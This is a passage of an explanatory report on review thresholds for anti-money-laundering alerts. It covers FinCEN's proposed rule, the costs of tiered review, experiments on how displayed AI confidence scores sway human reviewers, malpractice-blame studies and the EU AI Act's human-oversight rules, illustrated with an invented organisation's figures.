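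FinCEN does not appear to have finalised the rule by early December 2026. The comment period ended on 9 June. American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026), a seminar notice from September, was still advising banks on what to do before a final version, and Morrison Foerster described the rule as a proposal in late October. The rule would take effect 12 months after being finalised, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. For now, banks have to set thresholds under the existing rules.

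### Can an organisation raise recall without these costs?

For reviewers and queues, a low threshold is harmful mainly when the organisation changes nothing else.

**Better ranking** is the best option when available. If an improved system could flag 490 of the 500 positives in only 1,000 items, the queue would be no longer than at the original threshold of 0.10, so reviewers would have no new reason to miss positives. Precision would rise from 45% to 49%, and there would be 510 false alarms instead of 1,510. Building such a system takes time and confirmed examples, though, and some positives may look just like honest business.

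A low threshold does much less harm if the team reviews the highest-scoring items first. With 2,100 reviews a year and a threshold of 0.001, the team would then reach about 490 positives instead of 174. The remaining 3,900 items would wait indefinitely, so the threshold in practice would be close to 0.02 despite the written policy. The team would also have to reserve some reviews for sampling items below the threshold.

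**Tiered review** gives low-scoring items a cheaper first look. Suppose the organisation keeps its full review for items that score at least 0.10. For the 1,000 items between 0.02 and 0.10, someone does a $10 check and passes 200 of them on for full review, including 36 of the 40 positives. With 95% detection at full review, the results are:

| | Full review of everything above 0.02 | Tiered review |
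| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra cost compared with a threshold of 0.10 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Items in the full-review queue | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Precision of that queue | 24.5% | 40.5% |
| Combined recall | 93.1% | 92.3% |

Only 4% of the items in the quick-check queue are positives, so the low-prevalence effect could be serious for the people checking them. Even if they forwarded only 60% of the positives, combined recall would be about 90%, compared with 85.5% at a threshold of 0.10. The main queue would keep almost the same proportion of positives as before, which would protect the reviewers handling the strongest cases from the same effect.

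Hiring more staff would solve the delay. If the team could do 3,100 reviews a year instead of 2,100, the average time from flag to decision at a threshold of 0.02 would return to about eight hours. But each reviewer would still see three harmless items for every positive, so hiring would not directly reduce the low-prevalence effect. The same number of honest customers would also be under review, though they would wait less.

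Adding known positives to the queue is one way to try to keep reviewers alert. Wolfe's team tested seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect, including having two people search together and making people answer more slowly. Detection improved only when the team inserted short bursts of common targets, with feedback, among long stretches of rare ones without feedback, but this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra test cases was no better than having two people screen the images.

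For the invented organisation, bringing the queue at a threshold of 0.02 back up to 45% positives would take about 745 planted cases at $50 each, or around $37,000 in total. That money would probably be better spent on a second reviewer for a sample of items, at least until someone tests planted cases in transaction review.

Other remedies have mixed results. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, but prevalence had a stronger effect than reward. Letting people correct hasty answers removed the prevalence effect in one study but made only a marginal difference in difficult searches, according to *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*. Falsely telling people that they have missed targets can also make them less reluctant to say "present". A bank could hardly use such feedback, because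 it would put invented failures in analysts' performance records, which an examiner might read.

None of these measures changes a bank's incentive to file a weak report when not filing might lead to a fine. A bank could rank its customers well, review them promptly and still report everyone it had any doubt about. Better ranking would help investigators only if the bank also told them which reports it considered strong.

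## How do displayed confidence scores change reviewers' decisions?

Lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.02 gives the invented organisation's reviewers another 1,000 items, all scoring below 0.10, of which 40 are positives. If the screen shows the score, a reviewer who sees "4%" may close the case quickly, and the organisation then misses the positives it lowered the threshold to catch.

No published experiment appears to have tested this on a review queue with a low threshold, so it is an inference. Experiments on other tasks give it some support. They also show that displaying a score often changes how closely people follow a system without improving their final decisions.

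### Trust, reliance and joint accuracy

Researchers measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Stated trust is how much people say they trust the system. Reliance is how often they follow it. Joint accuracy is how often they make the correct final decision with the system's help.

Relying more on the system improves joint accuracy only if people follow it mainly when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of them with novices, that measured whether people did this. Attempts to help them, for example with explanations, worked in seven experiments, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

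An early experiment shows that reliance on an AI can change without a matching change in accuracy. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. For each of 40 people, participants first answered alone, then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half of the participants also saw a sentence giving the number of times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

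Participants who saw this sentence chose the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it slightly less often when its confidence was below 60%. The others relied on it about equally at every confidence level. The sentence did not significantly change joint accuracy. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI, and the AI was more accurate at every confidence level, so their own judgment was not a better alternative even when its confidence was low. With only 36 people in each half of the comparison, a small gain could also have gone undetected.

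People can change how they act on a system's predictions without changing how much they say they trust it. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed 150 people a series of rain forecasts and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people played loan officers, who rated each application, saw the system's estimate of how likely the borrower was to repay, and could then change their rating. Each participant used one of five versions of the system.

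Calibrating the scores made almost no difference to how closely people's decisions followed them. The original scores were off by only about nine percentage points on average for rain and six for loans, so the result might have been different if they had been badly calibrated.

A further adjustment did bring decisions closer to the scores, although stated trust hardly changed. It came from prospect theory, which holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. In the version Nizri and colleagues used, a displayed probability p feels like

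p^0.71 / (p^0.71 + (1 − p)^0.71)^(1/0.71)

Under this formula, people perceive a displayed 4% as about 9%, so the adjusted system would display about 1% to make them perceive 4%. Lowering the displayed score is the wrong change for a bank worried that its reviewers will dismiss low-scoring items. The experiment measured how much people relied on the scores, and closer agreement with the scores doesn't mean that people made better decisions.

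### How a displayed "4%" could lower recall

A low score could lead a reviewer to wrongly dismiss an item in two ways. One is automation bias, where the reviewer takes the score as the answer and barely reads the file. The other is anchoring, where the reviewer reads the file but starts from the displayed score, say 4%, and doesn't adjust their own estimate far enough from it.

A reviewer's accuracy won't reveal either problem, because someone who closes all 1,000 items unread is right 96% of the time.

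The table shows what happens if reviewers at a threshold of 0.02 still recognise 95% of the 450 positives that score at least 0.10, but become less likely to recognise the other 40.

| Share of the 40 recognised | Positives found among the 1,000 items | Combined recall | Review cost per positive found among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 38 | 93.1% | $1,316 |
| 75% | 30 | 91.5% | $1,667 |
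| 50% | 20 | 89.5% | $2,500 |
| 25% | 10 | 87.5% | $5,000 |
| 0% | 0 | 85.5% | no positives found |

If a miss costs $2,500, the extra reviews pay for themselves only when reviewers recognise at least half of the 40. In the last row, combined recall is the same as at a threshold of 0.10, but the organisation would still have a record of a person reviewing every item scoring 0.02 or more.

A low score is still evidence, and reviewers shouldn't ignore it. Suppose a reviewer knows that 24.5% of flagged items are positives, reads a file without seeing its score, and estimates a 50% chance that it is positive. The screen then shows a score of 4%. The odds of an item being positive are about 0.32 to 1 across the queue, but about 0.04 to 1 among items that score 4%. The reviewer should therefore divide their own odds by about eight, which lowers the estimate from 50% to 11%.

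If a miss costs $2,500 and wrongly freezing an account costs $200, the standard rule is to act when the probability of a true case is above 7.4%. The reviewer should still act on this item.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, describe departures from this calculation with two weights:

log odds of the final estimate = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds from the person's own information

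Someone who weighs everything correctly has b = d = 1. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as b greater than d, and automation neglect as b less than d. With d = 1, the same reviewer would reach these estimates:

| Weight on the score (b) | Estimate after seeing "4%" | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | act |
| 0.5 | 26% | act |
| 1 | 11% | act |
| 1.5 | 4% | dismiss |

So far, the calculation treats the score and the reviewer's reading as separate evidence. They often overlap, because both may depend on the customer's ten years of ordinary payments. If the reviewer has already taken into account everything behind the low score, the estimate should stay at 50%. Lowering it to 11% would count those ten years twice. Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake signal dependence neglect, and it can worsen the decisions of reviewers who give the AI too little weight as well as those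 who give it too much.

### Evidence from radiologists and fact-checkers

Agarwal and colleagues tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw an AI's probability for each condition in only some cases. The researchers judged the radiologists' answers against the average opinion of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

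Showing the radiologists the AI's probabilities moved their estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's and added about 4% to their time per case, but did not improve their average accuracy. Giving them the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%. In the model that best fitted their answers, radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own information (automation neglect) and treated the two as independent when they were not (signal dependence neglect).

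In the average, gains on some cases roughly cancelled out losses on others. Seeing the AI's probabilities improved radiologists' answers when the AI gave a condition a low probability, and made them worse when the probability was intermediate. Answers also got worse when the radiologist, working without the AI, had been confident that the condition was absent.

The benefit at low probabilities doesn't rule out the worry about "4%", because it is an average over all the patients with low scores, most of whom were healthy. Suppose that, without seeing scores, the invented organisation's reviewers give the 960 harmless items an average probability of 10% and the 40 positives an average of 60%. Seeing the scores lowers these averages to 7% and 30%. The reviewers' average error falls from 11.2 to 9.5 percentage points, even though the average probability they give the positives has halved. The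 lowest group in the radiology study also ran from 0 to 20%, so it can't show how people respond to 4% in particular.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to use the probabilities correctly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. A triage threshold already divides the work in a similar way. Their result supports hiding the score from the people who review flagged items, although the best arrangement for bank alerts could differ.

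A second experiment suggests how low scores might do harm. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied people who checked factual claims online. Their pre-analysis plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), specified 2,000 participants in the second round, each judging eight claims under each set of conditions. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement, and made less effort when the AI was confident.

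A score of 4% is a confident prediction, because it means the item is 96% likely to be harmless. If reviewers respond like the fact-checkers, they will put the least work into the items with the lowest scores. But they will also underweight the AI's predictions, which would help them catch some of the positives among those items. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger in a bank. In fact-checking, the best policy was to let the AI decide the claims it was confident about and show its predictions to people on the rest. But showing the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the work.

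In other tasks, people follow the AI too much. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions that went to people because the AI had low confidence in its answers. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly, and made no significant difference on the 76 it had got wrong. Even though the AI was unsure of these answers, people who saw its outputs adopted the wrong ones more often than not.

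### Accusing is harder than clearing

A reviewer who escalates a case is in effect accusing someone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people whether short personal accounts, such as a description of a car accident, were true. Each person read ten accounts along with a fictitious AI's verdict, shown on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), and answered on an identical slider. The AI was right 54% of the time for half the participants and 89% of the time for the other half.

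Participants placed their answers an average of 19 points closer to "true" than the AI did when its verdict was "lie", but only 5 points closer to "lie" when its verdict was "true". The gap between their answers and the AI's also grew as the AI's confidence rose, especially when its verdict was "lie".

Part of that last result is arithmetic, because a participant who ignored the AI and always answered 10 would be 15 points from a verdict of −5 and 55 points from a verdict of −45. The participants' answers also reflect a general habit of believing what people say, so the difference between the two kinds of verdict may have little to do with AI. The effect on triage could still be the same, because a reviewer would find it easier to agree with a low score than with a high one.

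Participants also lost much of the more accurate AI's advantage. Loconte and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen true account would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie, where guessing gives 0.50. That AI scored 0.90 alone, but people who had seen its verdicts scored only 0.76. Unlike a bank analyst, the participants had no legal duty to report lies and nothing to lose by missing one.

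### Can exaggerated confidence improve decisions?

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) deliberately showed people advice with more confidence than the evidence justified. Participants identified art periods and cities from pictures, detected sarcasm, and guessed people's incomes. They answered each question, saw the advice and its confidence level, and could then change their answer. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, standing in for an AI.

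The researchers modelled how people respond to advice, then chose a formula that pushed the displayed confidence further from 50% without changing the recommended answer. They tested it in a follow-up on two of the tasks, art and cities, with 50 British participants for each. Final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with the exaggerated confidence than with the original (8.5 points for art and 1.7 for cities).

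The likely reason is that the advice was more accurate than the participants. It was right 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the task, while participants alone were right 64% to 73% of the time. Participants changed their answers only about half the time after seeing the advice, and a stronger push toward the advice made them follow it more often when it was good.

An organisation that pays for human review needs people to catch what the system rates too low, so it would be a mistake here to push reviewers towards the system's rating. The formula stretches the score's log odds and moves them a fixed amount further from zero. If it only moved them by 1, without stretching them, a score of 4% would appear as 1.5%.

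To make reviewers take low-scoring items more seriously, the organisation would have to exaggerate the other way and display, say, 30%. This would mislead the reviewer. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead people, and describe it as not currently suitable for practical use. They didn't study how people adapt over time. A reviewer who sees hundreds of items marked 30%, nearly all of them harmless, will probably learn to discount the number. Until then, honest customers would face more wrongful freezes, and the bank's records would contain scores it knew to be false.

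A display can give a low score more weight, without misleading reviewers, by comparing it with the average risk. In the invented organisation, an item that scores 4% is eight times as likely to be a positive as the average item. "Eight times the normal risk" is as accurate as "4%" and also explains why the item is in the queue. It would take an experiment to find out whether reviewers would work harder on an item described this way.

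### Number, band, words or no score

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared several displays. In one experiment, 100 people in five groups each solved ten difficult visual puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six. In another, 80 people in four groups answered logic questions from a law-school admission test, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time.

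| What people saw | Accuracy on visual puzzles | Accuracy on logic questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 24.6% | not tested |
| AI's answer only | between 53.5% and 60.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| Answer and explanation by a language model | between 53.5% and 60.5% | 72.5% |

Adding probabilities to the answer made no significant difference on either task. On the puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2% for those who read explanations, but with 20 people in each group the difference could be due to chance. Different AI systems also produced the probabilities and the explanations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. The people who saw probabilities rated their trust in the AI at 4.54 out of 5, the highest of the three groups that gave ratings, although their accuracy was not significantly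 better.

**Words** had the largest effect, but only on the logic questions, where people could check the argument. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) found in an experiment with 752 people that showing the AI's reasoning, brief or long, increased both trust and agreement. It also led people to make less use of relevant knowledge that the AI lacked. For example, a bank analyst might remember that a customer's last three suppliers turned out to be shell companies. A fluent explanation of why the payment looks ordinary could make the analyst more likely to disregard that knowledge than a score of "4%" alone would.

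**Bands and colours** group scores into low, medium and high, or green, amber and red. Laboratory research on alarms suggests that separating strong alarms from weaker warnings helps people respond to real problems and skip false ones. With a recall-first threshold, the separation could also lead reviewers to skip real problems, because the 40 extra positives would all carry the weaker label. If green covered everything below 0.10, half the queue would look safe. This risk may be smaller when reviewers can open the file, because in alarm research many people ignore an alarm that is often wrong if they can't check it, but usually check if they can.

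Showing reviewers no score is a reasonable choice for items just above the threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) treats a confidence score's value as dependent on how well it separates an AI's correct answers from its mistakes. Each item scored between 0.02 and 0.10 is probably harmless, and the score does little to help reviewers find the 40 that aren't. Flagging these items has already used most of the system's information about them.

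Hiding the scores from reviewers won't work if the order of the queue reveals them. Reviewing the highest-scoring items first is a good way to limit delay, but the team will soon learn that the items at the end of the day scored lowest. Shuffling the items within each day's batch would hide this and still let the team review the highest-scoring batch first.

There is little evidence on how a score's prominence affects reviewers' decisions. None of the experiments described here varied the score's size, colour or position while keeping the information the same. A small grey "4%" in a corner may well do less harm than a large green one at the top, but that is a guess.

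### Showing the score after the first judgement

An organisation can also ask reviewers to record a decision before they see the score. This prevents the score from anchoring their first judgement, though the score can still change their final one. The organisation also gets a record of how often the score changes reviewers' minds, and in which direction.

Most experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review had people decide in steps like this, so they may understate how much a score influences a reviewer who sees it from the start as part of the alert.

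In a third experiment, Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles in stages. Accuracy was 37.0% before any help and 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, but they became more confident. The more confident people had been in their own first answer, the less likely they were to switch to a conflicting one from the AI. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale lowered the odds of switching by about 42%. Committing to a judgement before seeing the AI's answer may therefore help good reviewers resist the AI's mistakes, but also make confident bad reviewers less likely to accept its corrections.

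Showing the AI's confidence only after people have answered doesn't guarantee better decisions. Zhang and colleagues tried this, and joint accuracy didn't improve. Agarwal and colleagues had 35 of their radiologists read fifty cases without the AI and then again with it, but they didn't set out to test whether a delayed score works better than an immediate one.

The organisation could show scores only where they might prevent a miss, so reviewers would never see a low score such as 4%. Suppose reviewers work without scores, recognise 95% of positives and clear every harmless item. Of the 500 items that score 0.50 or more, they would dismiss about 168, including 18 of the 350 positives. The organisation could then reveal the scores for those 168 items and request a second look, at a cost of about $8,400. If the second look caught only half of the 18 positives, each one caught would cost about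 $960, which is less than the $1,250 per extra positive from lowering the threshold to 0.02.

### Testing a display on an organisation's own reviewers

The published experiments differ so much in task and participants that an organisation should test its own screen. It could show the score on a random half of the low-scoring items, but too few of those items are positives to give a reliable result. With 40 positives a year, each half would contain about 20, and if reviewers recognised 19 without the score and 15 with it, the difference could easily be chance.

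Old cases give a larger sample. The organisation needs about 140 judgements of positives with the score and 140 without to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in detection from 95% to 85%. Seven reviewers could each judge the same 40 confirmed positives, seeing the score on half of them. That would cost $14,000 at $50 a review, plus the cost of reviewing enough harmless items to disguise the test. A firm conclusion would need somewhat more than 280 judgements, because the same cases and reviewers would recur.

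The test should also measure review time, because displaying scores may reduce it. If seeing low scores let reviewers finish the 1,000 extra items in half the time, the organisation would save $25,000 a year. That would cover the cost of missing ten of the 40 positives at $2,500 a miss, but less than the cost of a single miss at $50,000.

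## How do regulation and liability change reviewers' use of a displayed score?

People in the display experiments had little to lose by disagreeing with the AI. A bank reviewer's decision goes into a case file with the reviewer's name, the date and often the score. If the customer later turns out to be a money launderer, an examiner can open that file and see what the reviewer saw.

### What a dismissal leaves in the file

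Suppose one reviewer dismisses a payment that scored 0.60, another dismisses one that scored 0.04, and both turn out to be laundered money. The first file shows that the system rated the payment more likely than not to be criminal and that a named person closed it anyway. It also helps a regulator argue that the bank had "reason to suspect" the payment, which is enough to trigger the duty to report. The second reviewer can answer that the system's estimate of the risk was only 4%.

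Escalating an honest customer's payment is much safer for the reviewer than clearing one that should have been reported. The customer can't find out about a suspicious activity report (SAR), and a bank normally pays no fine for filing an unnecessary one.

The reviewer's own incentives fit the same kind of formula as the institution's. If escalating a case costs the reviewer E in extra work, and dismissing a positive costs B in expected blame, the reviewer gains by escalating when

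p > E / B

In this invented example, escalation takes an hour of extra work, and the score on file doubles or halves the blame.

| Score on file | Expected blame for dismissing a positive | Reviewer escalates above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | equivalent to 20 hours' work | 5% |
| none | equivalent to 10 hours' work | 10% |
| 0.04 | equivalent to 5 hours' work | 20% |

If a miss costs the organisation $2,500 and a wrongful freeze costs $200, the organisation wants reviewers to escalate a case when the probability that a freeze is warranted is above 7.4%. If a reviewer puts that probability at 11% after weighing everything, including the score, the organisation wants the case escalated. A self-interested reviewer escalates it if the file shows a score of 0.60 but dismisses it if the file shows 0.04. At 6%, the organisation would rather close the case, but the reviewer still escalates it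 if the file shows 0.60. The reviewer has already used the score as evidence to estimate the probability, and then uses it again to judge how the decision will look on file.

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) describes a formal model by McLaughlin and Spiess in which people face an extra penalty for errors they make when they go against the AI's recommendation. In that model, decisions can improve if the AI makes a recommendation only when its score is very high or very low.

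*Radiologist burnout* reports that over 52% of respondents in a survey of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. The survey doesn't show how that fear changes radiologists' decisions. The paper also reports that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the images.

### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

An experiment led by Michael Bernstein measured part of this blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains that more than 1,300 ordinary adults acted as jurors in invented lawsuits. In one case a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other a lung cancer. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

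| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its "abnormal" results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, participants blamed the radiologist who missed the bleed significantly more when the AI had found it. When the AI had also missed it, blame did not fall significantly unless participants knew the AI's error rate. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that reviewers are blamed more for dismissing a high score than that a low score protects them.

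Error rates helped the radiologist in both cases, but the effects in the cancer case were only six to seven percentage points. With about 136 people in each group, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and seeing an error rate corrects that assumption. The 1% figure may also have given jurors reason to think the bleed was hard to see, because an AI that rarely misses bleeds had missed this one.

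When the invented organisation flags an item at a threshold of 0.02, the wording in the file affects how suspicious the item looks. "The system flagged this payment" suggests that the AI found something, while "the system gave this payment 4%" shows that 96 in 100 such payments are harmless. An organisation that hides scores from its reviewers should probably still store them, along with the share of similar items that turn out to be positives. It should also record that the reviewer didn't see the score.

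Whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result also affected blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result available, 74.7% sided with the patient. This fell to 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI's result and then again with it, although the mistake and the injury were the same. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the lower figure is close to the one when no AI was used, and that nobody knows whether a double read helps when the AI misses the abnormality.

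The follow-up measured blame, not accuracy. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author, said in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that such information could help people decide whether to buy an AI product or which workflow to require. But a hospital that chose double reading on this evidence alone would be managing its legal risk, and might not catch more bleeds.

### Do professionals judge in the same way?

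In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) put a similar question to 248 German physicians, who stood in for the medical experts that German courts appoint, and to 1,202 US and 1,358 German adults. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the patient's physician had accepted or rejected its advice.

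All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept a recommendation of the standard dose than to reject it. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of following the advice, because the physician who rejected it also departed from standard care.

Comparing only the cases where the patient received the non-standard dose gives a cleaner test. German physicians rated this decision about 6.1 out of 7 for reasonableness when the AI had recommended it, and 5.3 when the AI had recommended the standard dose. US adults rated it 5.2 and 4.7, while German adults showed no significant difference. So an AI's agreement can make a decision seem more reasonable to professionals too, at least when the treatment departs from the norm.

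### What carries over to an institution?

The percentages from these experiments don't carry over to a bank. Participants judged one doctor's treatment of one injured patient, and nobody asked them whether the hospital was at fault. They also read a short summary instead of sitting through a trial. Most malpractice suits against radiologists never reach trial, as AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* notes. A bank answers mainly to examiners, who can look at thousands of decisions and, under their manual, should tolerate isolated failures. Even FinCEN fined U.S. Bank's former risk officer over the caps on alerts, not over the dismissal of a particular alert.

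The direction of the effect may well carry over, because an examiner who finds a closed case with a high score will want to know why the reviewer closed it.

An examiner can also judge reviewers more fairly from many cases than from one case in hindsight. In the invented organisation, 150 of the 500 items that score 0.50 or more are harmless, so good reviewers should dismiss about 30% of the 500. If they dismiss almost none, they are probably escalating to protect themselves or following the score, which harms honest customers. An examiner who treated every dismissed high score as suspicious would encourage reviewers to escalate in this way.

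### Staff who overrode wrong scores

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied real decisions by call workers at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The workers decide which reports the county should investigate. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home scored 18 or more, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". A worker then needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

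A technical fault made some database queries return zeros, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and her co-authors recalculated the scores afterwards and compared them with the workers' decisions:

- Workers sent 66% of the cases with the mandatory label for investigation. Where the label was itself a mistake, they sent only 57%.
- Among cases displayed at 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others.
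- Cases that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the screen showed.

The outcomes suggest that the workers judged well. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

This is the best evidence here against the worry that a low score will lead reviewers to dismiss a real case. But these workers had advantages that many reviewers lack. They had the call itself, could open county records that still held the correct information, and had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after its introduction would do as well.

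The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. That fits an incentive to escalate when in doubt, but the study can't show the cause. Workers still disagreed with the tool despite the approval rule, closing about a third of the labelled cases. The rule may even have made closing a case feel safer, because a supervisor shared the responsibility.

The study has other limits. Most wrong scores were close to the correct ones. The "correct" score was only the tool's intended prediction, so a worker who overrode it could still have been right. Workers sent about 45% of all calls for investigation, so their task differed from looking for four positives in a hundred harmless items.

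A bank could copy the conditions, though it might not get the same result. It could make the original transactions and customer history easy to open from the score, and have new analysts practise without scores first.

### One cut-off instead of a full score

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested five displays on 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist decided on 50 simplified versions of real loan applications, ten with each display, and earned $0.10 for every correct decision. The AI's score, from 0 to 100, was its estimate of the chance that the applicant would repay on time.

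| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 68% |
| Full score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | **74%** |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

The specialists did best with a cut-off at 50, which gave them less information than the full score. They were six percentage points more accurate than without AI and four points more accurate than with the full score. Adjusting for which applications each person saw reduced the four-point gain to about three points, which was still statistically significant. The specialists also took about 7% less time with the cut-off than with the full score.

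The cut-off of 50 came from theory, as the point where someone relying only on the AI would switch from refusing a loan to approving it, given that both mistakes cost the same. The cut-offs of 30 and 70 did no better than showing no AI, so the benefit came from where the cut-off was set and not just from a simpler screen.

The mechanism depends on specialists giving the AI too little weight. A specialist with doubts about an applicant might ignore a score of 51, but "above 50" could mean anything up to 100, so it sounds like stronger support and more specialists follow it. The specialists usually followed the message if their own estimate was between 40% and 90%, and otherwise went with their own view.

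Following the AI was also the right choice here, because the specialists had no useful information that it lacked. The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, well above the specialists' accuracy under any display. An institution that pays for human review hopes its reviewers have, or can find, information the AI lacks. Also, no specialist faced an examiner, and Dreyfuss and Hoong set equal costs for the two mistakes. They note that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found no benefit from a simplified score in fact-checking.

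With unequal costs, applying the same theory could make a low-threshold queue worse. The invented organisation's reviewers should act on scores above 7.4%, so the display would show whether an item scored above or below that. Probably most of the 1,000 extra items between 0.02 and 0.10 would be labelled "below", which would push reviewers to dismiss the 40 positives among them. If the screen shows only that the system flagged an item, the cut-off is in effect 0.02, and reviewers can't tell from the screen which flags are weak and which are strong.

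### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply "high-risk" systems in a way that helps overseers keep automation bias in mind and lets them interpret the output correctly and override it. The Act requires two people to verify a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, and even there it allows exceptions.

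Whether this rule covers the screening discussed here depends on what the AI is used for. AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but the Bank of Finland notes an exception for detecting financial fraud. According to a Mondaq article by the law firm William Fry, the Commission's guidelines ordinarily exclude anti-money-laundering systems too, unless a bank also intends to use them to judge creditworthiness. Paul, Weiss describe these guidelines as a draft. So the rule would apply to the loan specialists' AI, but probably not to a bank's ordinary transaction monitoring.

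The EU has also postponed the duties. For stand-alone systems, including those for credit and employment decisions, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For systems built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry body.

Making reviewers aware of automation bias is also a weak remedy. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that ordinary compliance tests can't easily show whether oversight is effective. A provider could put a warning beside a large green "4%" and claim to have made reviewers aware of the bias, even if the reviewers dismissed every item marked this way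 without reading it.

The article doesn't specify whether to display a score. A provider that hid the score would still have to let overseers understand what the system can and can't do, but it could do this without showing a number on every case.

### FinCEN's statement on decisions not to file

In October 2025, FinCEN and the US banking regulators issued guidance that firms are neither required nor expected to document a decision not to file a SAR (FinCEN, 2025). FinCEN had encouraged such records since 2006. If a firm does keep one, a short statement is usually enough, though a complex investigation may justify more. The guidance does not change existing law.

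Before FinCEN issued this guidance, dismissing a case could mean extra work. An article on Mondaq reports that Treasury under secretary John Hurley acknowledged complaints about "an increasingly onerous level of documentation" for decisions not to file. When FinCEN announced the guidance, he said that reports should give law enforcement useful information instead of "overwhelming the system with noise".

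Less paperwork makes an honest dismissal easier, but it can also leave the reviewer more exposed to liability. If the system automatically stores a score of 0.60 and the reviewer writes nothing, the score may be the only evidence about a dismissed case that turns out to be real.

A short note on each dismissed high-scoring item is cheap protection. If the invented organisation's reviewers detect 95% of positives, they dismiss about 570 items a year that score 0.10 or more. Spending five minutes on each note would cost around $2,400 a year, assuming a $50 review takes an hour. The note should say what the reviewer checked, such as an invoice for roof tiles. For low-scoring items, "low score" shouldn't count as a reason, because it shows only that the reviewer saw the score.

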